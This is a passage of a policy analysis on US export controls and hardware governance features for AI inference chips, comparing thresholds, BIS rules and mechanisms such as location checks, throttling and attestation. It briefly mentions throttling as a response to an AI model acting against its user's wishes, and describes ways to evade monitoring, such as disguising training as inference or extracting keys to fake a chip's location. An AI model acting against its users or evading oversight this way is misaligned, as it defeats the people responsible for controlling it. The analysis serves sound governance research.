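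None of these figures includes SRAM. Suppose Nvidia slowed the Groq 3 LPU until its TPP was 1,500, which is below every threshold in paragraphs a and b. If the SRAM slowed in proportion, the chip could still read from it at about 23 terabytes per second, nearly six times the H20's rate, but its DRAM bandwidth could be zero. A link limit might cover the chip indirectly, because a buyer would need hundreds of them, with fast connections between them, to run a large model. It would not cover a chip that holds a whole small model on one die, as the HC1 does.

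### Measuring tokens

A regulator could measure a chip's output, in tokens per second on a standard model, instead of its components. This would treat HBM, SRAM and built-in weights alike, but the result depends heavily on the test.

Changing either the number of users or the model can reverse the chips' ranking, as the earlier comparisons of the H20 with the H100 and H800 showed. A regulator could test several workloads and use each chip's best score, which would at least stop an exporter from picking the workload on which its chip scores lowest.

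The test does not work for chips with built-in weights. The HC1 runs only Llama 3.1 8B, so it would score zero on any other standard model. If the regulator instead let each chip run its own model, it would need a way to compare 17,000 tokens per second from a small model with a few hundred from a large one. The natural conversion is to multiply tokens by the number of weights, but that counts multiplications, which is also the basis of TPP.

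A single Groq LPU cannot hold a large model, so the regulator would have to test a rack and divide the score by the number of chips. That per-chip score would change with the size of the model and of the rack.

Exporters would also want low scores, the reverse of the usual incentive in benchmarking. A company could ship a chip with mediocre software and improve the software after the sale. ByteDance's MegaScale-Infer showed that better software can nearly double a chip's output, so a chip could score well below the limit at first and exceed it later. A foundry also needs to know a chip's classification before there is a chip to test.

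A test based on a theoretical ceiling, like the one the roofline model calculates, would not depend on software. But that calculation needs only peak arithmetic and memory bandwidth, so it amounts to a more elaborate version of the two-part test. It could include SRAM, but because almost every processor has some fast SRAM on its die, the rule would have to count only SRAM large enough to hold a useful share of a model's weights. The H100 has tens of megabytes and the Groq 3 LPU has 500, so a capacity threshold could separate them, though designers would soon design chips around that threshold too.

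### Exempting chips by intended use

An exemption for inference would keep the current measure but exclude chips based on their purpose. US rules already contain exemptions by purpose, which differ in how much control a seller has over whether a chip qualifies. Note 2 to 3A090 excludes chips with a TPP below 4,800 that are not designed or marketed for data centres. The GAIN bill had a similar exemption, according to ExecutiveGov. Both exemptions depend heavily on how the seller markets the chip.

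The November 2026 rule on data centres exempts commercial recommender systems because the Bureau of Industry and Security believes they "do not pose the same national security threat". The exemption depends on how an operator uses the chips. Morrison Foerster points out that if a data centre changes from an exempt use to a restricted one after the sale, whoever makes the transfer may need a licence, even if they had no part in the original export. An exemption based on actual use can work only with such a duty and some means of checking, because a company such as ByteDance runs both recommenders and language models and could move chips between them in an afternoon.

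For inference in general, the exemption would be much harder to defend, because chips sold for inference can also help to train models.

The table compares the options on the H20, on the slowed LPU described above, and on the HC1.

| Test | H20 | SRAM chip with a TPP of 1,500 | HC1 | What makers would do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPP and density | misses | misses | probably covers | slow the arithmetic and keep fast memory |
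| Adding DRAM bandwidth | covers | misses | probably covers, through TPP | hold DRAM just under the limit or use SRAM |
| Adding a combined memory and link figure | covers | covers only if the links are fast | probably covers, through TPP | keep more traffic inside one package |
| Measured tokens | depends on the workload | covers if the test is per system | depends on the standard model | ship slow software and improve it later |
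| Exemption for inference | already outside | already outside | releases | market more chips for inference |

The exemption is the only option that cannot bring additional chips under the rules. Adding DRAM bandwidth to the measure would improve the line most for the least effort, because chipmakers already publish the figure and a laboratory can check it.

### The January 2026 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has since included a DRAM bandwidth limit in a published rule, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on 15 January. The rule allows case-by-case review of exports to China and Macau for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and total DRAM bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Applications for other chips still face a presumption of denial.

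BIS uses these limits to decide how to review a licence application, but whether an exporter needs a licence still depends on 3A090 and the other controls. A chip with the H20's TPP and die area but 10,000 gigabytes per second of DRAM bandwidth would be outside 3A090, so the January limits would never apply to it. The H200, however, needs a licence for China even if BIS views the application favourably.

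| Chip | TPP | DRAM bandwidth (GB/s) | Licence for China under 3A090? | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 2,368 | 4,000 | apparently not | none under this entry |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 | yes | case by case |
| AMD MI325X | about 20,900 | 6,000 | yes | case by case |
| Google Ironwood | 36,900 | 7,400 | yes | presumption of denial |

BIS seems to have set the limits to fit particular products. It names the H200 and the MI325X as examples, and the MI325X is within 1% of the TPP limit.

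"Total DRAM bandwidth" is the combined rate at which data moves between the chip and all its DRAM, whether that is HBM in the same package or graphics memory outside it. "Interconnect bandwidth" is the combined rate in both directions over all the chip's inputs and outputs, including its connection to the host computer but not its links to other chips in the same package. An exporter must count all DRAM traffic as either DRAM bandwidth or interconnect bandwidth.

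The rule limits DRAM bandwidth but not interconnect bandwidth, which applicants only have to report. If a chip reaches some of its DRAM over an external link and the exporter counts that traffic as interconnect, the traffic is left out of the DRAM total. A maker whose chip is near the 6,500 GB/s limit could therefore move memory behind a link and still qualify. A limit on combined DRAM and interconnect bandwidth, like the one in the GAIN bill, would prevent this.

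Chips that meet both limits must also ship from the United States, because BIS kept the presumption of denial for exports from other countries. Before they ship, an independent laboratory headquartered in the United States must confirm their specifications, though it may test a sample from each batch. The exporter must certify that the sale will not delay American orders or divert foundry capacity from them, which is close to what the chip industry had objected to in the GAIN bill four months earlier. The recipient must screen its customers, and BIS wants the facility to control remote access for inference as well as training.

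A cap on volume does the most to discourage special versions for China. A company's exports of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what it has shipped to customers in the United States, measured in TPP. If Nvidia had shipped 100,000 H200s to American customers, it could send up to 50,000 to China. A chip with no American sales could not be exported to China at all. The applicant must also explain any change in a model's specifications since its launch. A company could get around the cap by also selling a weakened chip in the United States, but only if enough American customers wanted it.

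### The Groq 3 LPU under the January rule

The Groq 3 LPU has a TPP of about 9,600, so it needs a licence for China but is well below the 21,000 limit. Its DRAM bandwidth is zero if it works from SRAM alone. If the system also gives it DRAM, the exporter must count that traffic, but not the 150 terabytes per second from its SRAM, which is 23 times the DRAM limit. BIS wrote the definition with the H200 and MI325X in mind. DRAM bandwidth is a good guide to how fast those chips can generate text, but it doesn't indicate how fast an LPU can.

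The launch date is a more serious obstacle. In the rule's summary, BIS limits case-by-case review to chips that are "commercially available in the United States at the time of publication". BIS published the rule on 15 January 2026, and Nvidia announced the Groq 3 LPU on 16 March, so the chip does not meet that condition. Groq's first LPU, which is slower and years older, would meet it.

But the condition does not appear in the amended regulations. They require applicants to report American shipments and comply with the cap, and a chip that went on sale in March could meet both requirements once enough American customers had received it. As with the confusion over transfer rates in 2023, the regulatory text is what binds exporters. An applicant could reasonably argue that the LPU qualifies for case-by-case review. BIS could reply that its summary shows it intended the condition to apply,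 and could refuse the licence anyway because the review is discretionary.

Whether Nvidia wants such a licence is in dispute. In March, Reuters reported that the company was preparing LPUs for China. Two days later, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the story "totally false". In August, The Information cited two Nvidia employees who said that small shipments would begin by the end of 2026 and that several Chinese customers had placed orders. An Nvidia spokesperson told Tom's Hardware that this report was incorrect, and that the company had "no LPU sales in the China market today" and no China-specific LPU on its roadmap (*Nvidia denies report it will ship Groq-based LPUs to China by year-end*).

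Tom's Hardware pointed out that the spokesperson's statement, which concerned current sales and a China-specific product, was narrower than Huang's denial. It is also narrower than the report by The Information, whose sources described unchanged silicon with new software to let the LPU work with processors available in China instead of Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform, which Nvidia cannot sell there. Nvidia could later sell its standard LPU in China without contradicting the statement, unless the new software counted as making the LPU a China-specific product.

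The same sources said the chip needed no changes because it already fell within US export rules. If they meant that Nvidia can ship it without a licence, their claim conflicts with the published figures. The chip's TPP is 9,600, twice the 4,800 threshold, and paragraph a would apply even if the advertised rate counted skipped multiplications. A conventional single-die chip would have to lose at least three-quarters of that TPP to fall outside both paragraphs. If the sources meant that the LPU is eligible for case-by-case review, they may be right, but Nvidia would still need a licence from BIS. Beijing could also block the sale, as it did with the H20.

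### Twelve million TPP in a data centre

Until November 2026, a Chinese company could often rent chips abroad that it was not allowed to import. The law firm Wiley, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, traces this to a 2009 advisory opinion in which BIS concluded that selling computing power over a network was not subject to the export rules. The November rule narrows that position. It requires a licence for covered chips if the exporter knows a data centre will use them to supply more than 12 million TPP in total to companies from China or other arms-embargoed countries.

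Morrison Foerster notes that the threshold also applies across "linked" data centres, which are sites networked to share work as a single unit, so an operator can't halve its count by splitting a cluster between two buildings. Operators that were already supplying this much computing have 90 days from 19 November to get a licence.

The rule adds up TPP, so it counts an H100 and an H200 equally, even though the H200 has 43% more memory bandwidth. The table shows what 12 million TPP amounts to in each kind of chip.

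| Chip | Number needed | Main fast memory (TB) | Bandwidth of that memory (TB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 758 | 61 | 2,540 |
| H200 | 758 | 107 | 3,640 |
| H20, if it counted | 5,068 | 487 | 20,300 |
| Groq 3 LPU | 1,250 | 0.6 | 187,500 |

The gap is smaller in measured output than in bandwidth, but it runs in the same direction. At the speeds reported for DeepSeek R1 or its close relative, 758 H100s would generate about 1.6 million tokens per second and 5,068 H20s about 3.6 million. DeepSeek's design suits the H20 poorly, so the difference would be larger with many other models. By contrast, the compute count overstates LPUs if the concern is how large a model a data centre can run, because the 1,250 LPUs could hold only four copies of Llama 3 70B at 16 bits.

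The H20 row is hypothetical because the H20 appears to fall outside the entries that the rule covers. An exporter would apparently need no licence under the rule, however many H20s it exported.

It is less clear whether H20s already in the building count towards the 12 million. If they do, an operator that serves Chinese customers with 5,068 of them has used up its allowance, and a single H200 for the same customers would need a licence. If they don't, the operator could add 757 H200s to an unlimited stock of H20s. Moonshot's and ByteDance's work on mixed systems suggests that this combination would be very capable. BIS is taking comments on the rule until 19 January 2027 and could resolve the question by adding one sentence.

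### Designing around the line

A common objection to all these measures is that chipmakers will design around any limit a regulator publishes. Nvidia's record supports this objection: it built the H800, the H20 and apparently the RTX6000D to fit under successive limits. The RTX6000D's reported memory bandwidth of 1,398 gigabytes per second also suggests that Nvidia's April 2025 letter contained the limit of 1,400 gigabytes per second that Intel described.

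The RTX Pro 5500, a workstation card from September 2026, is a newer and less certain case. TweakTown's *NVIDIA debuts RTX PRO 5500 Blackwell workstation GPU* (2026) gives its bandwidth as 1.4 terabytes per second, a rounded figure that could be just below or just above the limit. The card has 84 gigabytes of memory on a 416-bit connection, a width that puzzled Udinmwen in *Nvidia built a 600 W workstation monster with 84 GB of memory* (2026). At that width, bandwidth is below 1,400 gigabytes per second only if each data line carries less than about 26.9 gigabits per second. Nvidia's RTX 5090 gaming card runs its memory at 28 gigabits per second, which would give the new card a bandwidth of 1,456 gigabytes per second. One would expect engineers designing to a limit to choose an odd width and a slightly reduced speed, but those choices would not prove that they did so for that reason.

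Bandwidth can't be the whole explanation. TechRadar's *The RTX PRO 5500 runs the exact same GB202 configuration* reports that the RTX Pro 5500 has the same processor configuration as the RTX 5090. If it also had the same dense 8-bit rate, about 838 trillion operations per second, its TPP would be about 6,700 and paragraph a would apply. Yet Tom's Hardware's *China’s tech giants drop $35 billion on export-compliant Nvidia RTX Pro 5500* describes it as fully compliant with US restrictions. Nvidia may have limited the card's TPP to just under 4,800, where Note 2 excludes chips that are not for data centres, or it may be relying on a licence exception.

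The cards are labeled for workstations, but ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent reportedly ordered more than three million of them for over $35 billion. It is hard to believe that they wanted that many for workstations. If Note 2 is what exempts the card, an exemption based on intended use has failed in the expected way.

Supporters of thresholds can answer that a chip built to fit under a limit may still be a worse chip. Based on the reported totals, each RTX Pro 5500 costs about $11,700, close to the $12,000 that IFP assumed for an H20, but has only about 35% of the H20's bandwidth. A Chinese buyer therefore pays about 2.8 times as much for each gigabyte per second, or more than four times as much at the $17,999 list price that TechRadar found. Electricity also costs more, because matching one H20's bandwidth takes almost three cards, which at 600 watts each draw about 1,700 watts, compared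 with 400 for the H20.

In return, the buyer gets twice the H20's arithmetic throughput if the card's TPP is just under 4,800, so the card is better than the H20 at prefill. The card also has more memory than an H100.

A limit thus hurts buyers more when it restricts something they need. The 2022 link limit did little harm to Nvidia's customers, because the H800 computed as fast as the H100. The 2023 arithmetic limit made the H20 poor at pretraining but left it excellent at decode. Limiting memory bandwidth to 1,400 gigabytes per second slows decode directly, and changing a chip's other specifications can't recover that speed while the weights stay in DRAM. Moving the weights to SRAM would recover it, but each model would then need hundreds of chips.

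The shortage of compliant cards is due to manufacturing, not the limit, and would shrink if Nvidia made more of them. Nvidia reportedly told customers that orders far exceeded planned production and that it could fill only about 10% of them. A later Tom's Hardware report, *Nvidia can only fulfill 1% of China’s massive $70 billion GPU order*, lowered the share to 1% of a larger total.

Evidence from the rental and smuggling markets is more relevant to whether controls impose costs, though it mostly concerns enforcement. Downing (2026) reports in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* that, by early November, the black-market price of a rack of Nvidia's B300 chips had risen to $2.8 million and Nvidia had imposed a 51% quota for non-Chinese business on its overseas cloud partners. After the data-centre rule, Nanos and colleagues relayed reports that Nvidia had told manufacturers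 to halt AI server shipments to four South-East Asian countries, that data-centre operators with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their chips, and that banks had frozen related loans.

That pressure falls mainly on the chips that 3A090 already covers. In the same month, the Commerce Department added the cloud company Megaspeed and six affiliates to the Entity List over concerns that they were diverting advanced accelerators to China. Even that action may leave a loophole for weaker hardware, according to Shilov (2026) in *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips*.

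## Do inference chips need governance features?

Data-centre inference chips probably need location verification, and those that can load any model may also need a way to show which one they are running. Operation counters and other features designed for training suit them less well. Small chips for devices such as cameras need none of these features. Needs also vary with the hardware, because a single H20 can run a 70-billion-weight model, while Groq's LPUs can run it only in groups of a hundred or more.

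Congress is already settling part of the question with the Chip Security Act, which would require exported AI chips to have a mechanism for detecting smuggling. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on 26 March, according to its press release *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026). In November, Rehman wrote in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) that the bill was being negotiated as part of the annual defence bill, with a final text expected in December. The Senate version (U.S. Congress) defines covered chips by entry 3A090 and related entries, so it has the same gap as the export rules. Every exported H100 would need the mechanism, but an H20 apparently would not.

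### Why cover them?

Running a model can do harm, as can training one. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect substantial danger from both inference on finished models and further training of them. Ansari points out that a model can become more capable by reasoning for longer, without extra training, and limits on training compute do not capture this. One reply is that chip speed matters little for some harms. Someone who wants a single set of instructions for a weapon needs only a few thousand tokens, which almost any chip can generate. The case for governance features is stronger for harms that need volume, such as reading a whole population's messages or attacking thousands of computer networks.

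Inference capacity also limits how many AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) an actor can run at once. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma and Forzani, 2026) treats risk as depending on both the quality of a model's output and how many tokens it produces per second. Ant Group served 48 users per H20. At that rate, a million H20s could run 48 million agents, each producing about 15 tokens per second, not counting the chips needed for prefill.

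A dangerous project might need relatively few inference chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers how to stop AI models from doing prohibited research. It concludes that inference takes so few chips that monitoring would give high confidence only if it covered virtually all the relevant clusters. Such coverage is harder to achieve when clusters are small. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that satellites reliably find data centres above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. It also cites a catalogue by the research group Epoch AI, which had located the buildings housing only 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Inspectors are unlikely to find a small cluster after its chips are sold, but tracking each chip from the factory does not lose effectiveness in the same way as clusters shrink.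 This is a good reason to build governance features into inference chips before sale.

Buyers would also move towards any class of chip that a rule exempted, as Chinese companies did with the H20. Scher and Thiergart expect countries under an agreement to put substantial effort into overcoming the limits of inference-only chips. Buyers would have less reason to switch to avoid a governance feature than to avoid an export ban, because the feature is a smaller burden. Honest buyers would be unlikely to redesign a data centre to avoid a location check, but the smugglers it is meant to catch might.

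### Why leave them out?

Many inference chips are too small to matter. About 495 of Google's Coral Edge TPUs would be needed to match the TPP of one H100. Ansari cites the researcher Puri's warning that lowering compute thresholds far enough to catch miniature AI systems would disrupt many harmless academic and business uses. Puri also found that small models can be dangerous, but putting a governance feature on every camera chip would be an expensive way to deal with them.

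Legislators have accepted this argument. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026) contains a version of the chip security requirement that excludes chips "not designed or marketed" for AI data centres. An earlier U.S. House draft would have let the Commerce Secretary narrow the definition similarly. Both would spare the makers of camera chips, but they rely on the kind of marketing test that may have let the RTX Pro 5500 through.

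Industry objects to the cost and feasibility of the tracking requirements, which SIA called "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Representative Bill Foster, who co-sponsors the bill, replied that Nvidia staff had privately told him they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to requests for comment, so this claim rests on a sponsor's account of a conversation. Independent estimates partly support him. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* estimates that a software-based system would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, from September 2026, calls the cost "feasible but non-trivial". CSET's plan includes physical inspections, so the IAPS figure is too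 low for a complete system.

Governance features can also create security weaknesses. Location checks require each chip to hold a secret key, and Scher and Thiergart warn that anyone who extracted the key could fake the chip's location. The servers that query the chips would be another target. Huizenga's text would require the Commerce Department to study whether stronger mechanisms introduce new vulnerabilities, which is sensible but leaves the question open.

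Start-ups would pay the most per chip, because they have fewer chips to spread the cost over. If each designer had to build its own network for $1 million, a company that shipped 5,000 chips would pay $200 per chip, while one that shipped five million would pay 20 cents. Huizenga's text exempts foundries unless they also design the chip, so a start-up could not leave the job to TSMC. CSET recommends that a trusted third party, certified by BIS, run the servers for all designers. That would remove most of the difference in network costs, but not the difference in engineering costs. Nvidia's H100 already has a secure area that could hold a key and sign messages, whereas a start-up might have to design one.

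*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests that secure governance hardware could go first to the data centres that train the most powerful models. If the hardware is scarce, putting it on every inference chip would leave less for those data centres. This argument is weaker for location checks, which need little or no new hardware on chips that already have a secure area.

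### Which features suit an inference chip?

The table combines Ansari's readiness ratings with an assessment of how each feature would fit three kinds of inference hardware. "Needs research" means the idea is plausible but has no working prototype suited to governance.

| Feature | Readiness | Programmable chip with DRAM | Rack of SRAM chips | Chip with built-in weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location verification | near-term in software | useful | useful, perhaps once per rack | useful, may need an added part |
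| Expiring licence | needs research | possible, but can interrupt services | possible, once per rack | possible, but can interrupt services |
| Usage metering | needs research | should count memory traffic | should count tokens | should count tokens |
| Workload attestation | needs research | useful | must cover many chips | useful only for adapters |
| Limits on links | near-term outside the chip, speculative on it | suits text services | can prevent use of large models | little effect on a one-chip model |
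| Throttling | needs research | simulated on a GPU | needs different controls | needs different controls |

Location verification is the closest to ready of these features, and it suits inference well. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with its secret key and returns. Because signals cannot travel faster than light, the response time limits how far the chip can be from the server. A chip that responds to a server in Singapore within four milliseconds is at most 600 kilometres away, so it cannot be in mainland China. CNAS (2025) recommends that designers add this function so that owners can prove this about their chips. An inference service usually has to be online to reach its users, so its chips can respond more easily than those in a training cluster that the owner keeps offline.

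A missing response to a location check proves little, however, because the chip may be broken or switched off. CSET therefore expects location checks to produce leads for inspectors, and says the method's shortcomings have received too little attention. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes BIS's resources as extremely constrained, which limits how many leads the agency could follow.

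An expiring licence is harder to justify. The chip slows down or stops unless its owner regularly obtains a new signed authorisation. In one scheme that Ansari describes, an unlicensed GPU falls to 1% of its normal performance. Another design spreads up to 10,000 small licence-checking circuits across the chip, each with about 40,000 transistors. Together they would equal at most 0.5% of the H100's transistor count or 1.5% of the first Groq LPU's, so they would fit. But stopping an inference chip interrupts any service that depends on it, which could include a hospital's records system, whereas a paused training run can resume later. Ansari also expects countries that import chips to resist a switch that a foreign government controls. Huizenga's text does not direct the Commerce Department to require expiring licences.

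Meters that count operations would often give misleading results. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes banning training runs above 10^24 operations. A thousand of Taalas's HC1 chips, running at their reported speed, would perform that many in about six weeks without changing any of their built-in weights. A meter for inference should count something closer to output, such as tokens or bytes read from memory. The H100 already has counters for memory accesses, according to Ansari, but they were designed for debugging and are accessible through the firmware.

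With workload attestation, a chip produces a signed record of the software or model it ran. Scher and Thiergart also describe a stricter version, in which chips run only approved combinations, such as inference with Llama 70B on one type of server. In April 2026 Ansari wrote that existing GPU implementations were limited to one GPU at a time. They therefore can't attest large training runs, but they could attest inference with a model that fits on one chip, so the feature could be ready for some inference services first.

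Knowing which model is running does not reveal what people are using it for, though. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* discusses classifiers that would read prompts, outputs and tool use to detect prohibited research. These would address the harm more directly but intrude much more on privacy. Ansari found almost no published work on governing inference as it happens, and advises governments to fund research before writing laws that depend on immature features.

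Bandwidth limits would let a group of chips, called a pod, exchange data quickly with each other but only slowly with anything outside. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips with enough outside bandwidth for text but too little for the updates that training requires. Inspectors could enforce the limit with networking equipment and cameras, without needing to see any code. The limit might also block permitted services that handle images or video.

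SRAM systems fit this badly. Llama 3 70B needs 140 Groq 3 LPUs even at 8 bits per weight, which is more than the pod holds. Splitting the model between two pods would mean sending about 16 kilobytes between them for each token, instead of a few bytes of text. A looser limit, such as the one gigabyte per second in BIS's 2023 example, would allow that traffic, but it would also allow some training. Ansari cites a training run, INTELLECT-1, that synchronised its computers only every 38 minutes. At one gigabyte per second, sending a complete set of new 16-bit weights for a 10-billion-weight model would take 20 seconds.

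### Slowing a chip while it runs

Ma and Forzani designed four controls that would slow a GPU on command. They tested them only in a simulator, on a model of Nvidia's A100. Three of the controls act on the L2 cache, a pool of fast memory between the GPU's processing units and its DRAM. The fourth restricts access to the small memories inside the processing units. The table shows how much the matrix multiplications in each phase slowed at the most severe setting.

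| Control | Setting | Loss in prefill | Loss in decode |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 capacity | one-eighth of normal | 80% | 3% |
| L2 delay | eight times normal | 3% | 80% |
| L2 response rate | one-eighth of normal | 66% | 19% |
| Access to memory inside processing units | one-eighth of normal | 63% | 17% |

Prefill uses the same data many times, so a smaller cache forces the chip to fetch it repeatedly from DRAM. In decode, the chip sits idle until delayed data arrives, so a regulator could slow text generation by delaying data while leaving prefill almost unaffected. Training, like prefill, uses a lot of arithmetic, so it would probably keep most of its speed under the same delay, but Ma and Forzani did not test training.

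The controls would add little circuitry. By the paper's formulas, all four would need about 26,000 flip-flops, circuits that each store one bit, on a chip with tens of billions of transistors. After a cut, performance settled within 5,000 to 80,000 clock cycles. The paper converts the higher figure to about 50 milliseconds, but at the A100's clock speed it is nearer 57 microseconds. Six other GPU programs, including scientific and graphics software, mostly slowed much less than the language model did, although switching off processing units slowed nearly every program.

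The delay is less effective in some conditions that matter for inference. In one test, the prefill controls became more effective than the delay at a batch size between 512 and 1,024. The part of decode that reads each user's context was also much less sensitive to the delay. The simulated contexts averaged about 2,000 tokens, and agents that work for hours can accumulate far longer ones, so the overall slowdown might be well below 80%.

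Throttling of this kind would do little against a large operator who planned for it, since using five times as many chips would offset an 80% cut in speed. Ma and Forzani were mainly concerned with an AI model that acts against its user's wishes. In that case, a partial slowdown that allows time for an investigation could be better than a shutdown. They assume that nobody can alter the circuits, and they leave it to others to detect the danger and send the command.

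The results do not apply directly to more specialised chips. Groq's LPU has no L2 cache to shrink or delay, and the HC1 does not fetch its main weights. A designer could slow the clock on either chip, or delay the links between LPUs, but nobody has published a comparable test.

### Governing a rack or a fixed model

A single LPU is of little use to a smuggler because it holds only a small part of a model. The smallest unit that can run a large model is the 256-chip rack, which has far fewer external connections than chips. A single secure module at those connections could verify the rack's location and count the tokens that leave it. Scher and Thiergart describe a similar design for a GPU or a server, with a secure processor inside an enclosure that destroys the chip if anyone tampers with it. They think one version could be ready for testing in under two years and fit existing chips.

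A rack is harder to seal than a chip, because technicians have to open it to replace failed parts. Ansari argues that even a state with a specialised laboratory could not economically alter thousands of chips one by one. But using one module per rack, instead of protecting every LPU, would cut the number of successful attacks needed to run one large model from more than a hundred to one.

A chip with built-in weights already fixes which model runs, so attesting to the main model adds almost nothing. But the adapter can change, and it could stop the model from refusing dangerous requests, so a record of which adapter the chip has loaded would still be informative. Location also matters, since a smuggled HC1 would keep running its model for as long as the hardware lasted.

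Adding a location check could be awkward if the chip has no programmable secure area, because the maker would have to put the key in a separate part on the circuit board, which a smuggler might detach. Huizenga's text does not direct the Commerce Department to require physical changes to hardware for location checks. It also accepts audits or signed inventories, so the maker could rely on those instead. Rehman objects that the "periodic" audits in the committee's version would give a dishonest owner time to move the evidence. Surprise visits would fix that, but BIS would need the staff to make them.

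### Inference hardware in an international agreement

Some researchers see inference-only chips as a way to verify compliance rather than a loophole. If an agreement banned large training runs, a country could show that a data centre complied by filling it with chips that cannot train. Scher and Thiergart include this idea among their verification mechanisms and estimate that it needs one to four years of development. They name Groq's chips, Amazon's Inferentia and Etched's Sohu as candidates, but warn that not all current inference chips are limited enough, citing a 2023 blog post about using Inferentia for training.

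In later work from the same organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Scher and colleagues propose regulating how chips are used instead. They count inference chips as AI chips and would require any cluster with more computing power or memory than 16 H100s to be in a monitored facility, where inference on existing models could continue. Nobody would then have to prove that a chip cannot train models, but inspectors would have to establish what the chips were doing.

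One way to do that is to monitor power use. An inspector could read the code and record the pattern of power use while a data centre ran an approved model, then watch only for departures from that pattern. Without such a baseline, Scher and Thiergart think an operator could disguise training as inference by making it perhaps 20% less efficient, a loss that a government could easily accept. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) adds cameras to show that nobody has swapped or altered the chips, and inspections to find hidden rooms that could contain undeclared ones.

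If the agreement permitted a class of hardware, inspectors could pay less attention to the workload but would have to examine the chips much more closely. They would need the design files to confirm that the circuits cannot write new weights or run the backward pass. They would have to cut open a random sample of chips to see whether they matched the design, and check the firmware again after every update. They would also have to look for other chips in the building, because a few racks of GPUs could update the weights while the permitted chips generated the practice answers for training.

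The HC1 comes closest to passing such an inspection. An inspector at the foundry could check the two layers that differ between models against an approved set of weights, and another at the data centre could send test prompts and check the answers against a reference copy. The owner could not then load a more dangerous model, which is a stronger guarantee than any software can give.

This would still not make the chip safe in unlimited numbers. Its output could help to train other models, and many copies could do harm that one could not. If researchers later found that the approved model was dangerous, its developer could not update the fixed weights, and the authorities would have to find and remove the chips.

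### Three rules applied to four chips

The table compares three rules. The first covers every chip above the 3A090 thresholds, the second covers clusters above the limit in Scher and colleagues' agreement, and the third sets lighter requirements for inference chips. The cluster limit is a combined TPP of 253,184 or 1,280 gigabytes of memory. The third rule defines an inference chip as one that cannot practically update a model's main weights, regardless of how the seller describes it.

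| Chip | Compute line | Cluster limit | Lighter rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Coral Edge TPU | outside | covered above about 7,900 chips | no features |
| Nvidia H20, 96 GB | apparently outside | covered from 14 chips, by memory | full features, because it can train |
| Groq 3 LPU | covered | covered from 27 chips, by TPP | location check for each rack |
| Taalas HC1 | probably covered | covered from between 4 and 117 chips, depending on its true peak | location check and a record of adapters |

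The compute threshold is the simplest to apply, but it would require the full set of features on a single LPU, which can do very little alone, and none on an H20. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Mast, 2026) proposed a licensing definition that would cover the H20 by reusing the GAIN AI Act's bandwidth limits, while excluding ordinary server processors. A feature requirement could use the same definition.

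The cluster limit follows capacity more closely. Its memory test applies to H20 clusters at 14 chips, while the TPP test would apply only at 107. The limit still misses some powerful machines. Eight of the 141 GB H20s have 1,128 GB of memory and little more TPP than one H100, so they are below both limits, yet a server with eight of these chips ran the 1.6-trillion-weight DeepSeek-V4-Pro in the LMSYS test.

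Enforcement is the greater difficulty. The limit is about 625 times smaller, in computing power, than the data centres that satellites can reliably find, and 14 H20s draw less than 6 kilowatts. A regulator could apply the limit only if it already knew where most of the chips were. So in practice, the cluster rule would need location checks or a registry for individual chips, including chips it did not otherwise cover.

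The lighter rule would cost start-ups the least and avoid useless meters on chips such as the HC1. Its weakness is the definition, because testing what the hardware can do would require inspection as close as a permitted class of chips would need under a treaty.

A government could combine the last two rules by requiring a location check on every data-centre AI chip and adding further duties only for large clusters. The location checks would give the regulator the information needed to apply the cluster limit, and a customer with one server would not need a meter or licence. This would also suit machines that mix chips, such as the systems AMD plans to build from Taalas's technology and its own GPUs, because the regulator could add up the whole machine's capacity without first deciding whether it was for training or inference.
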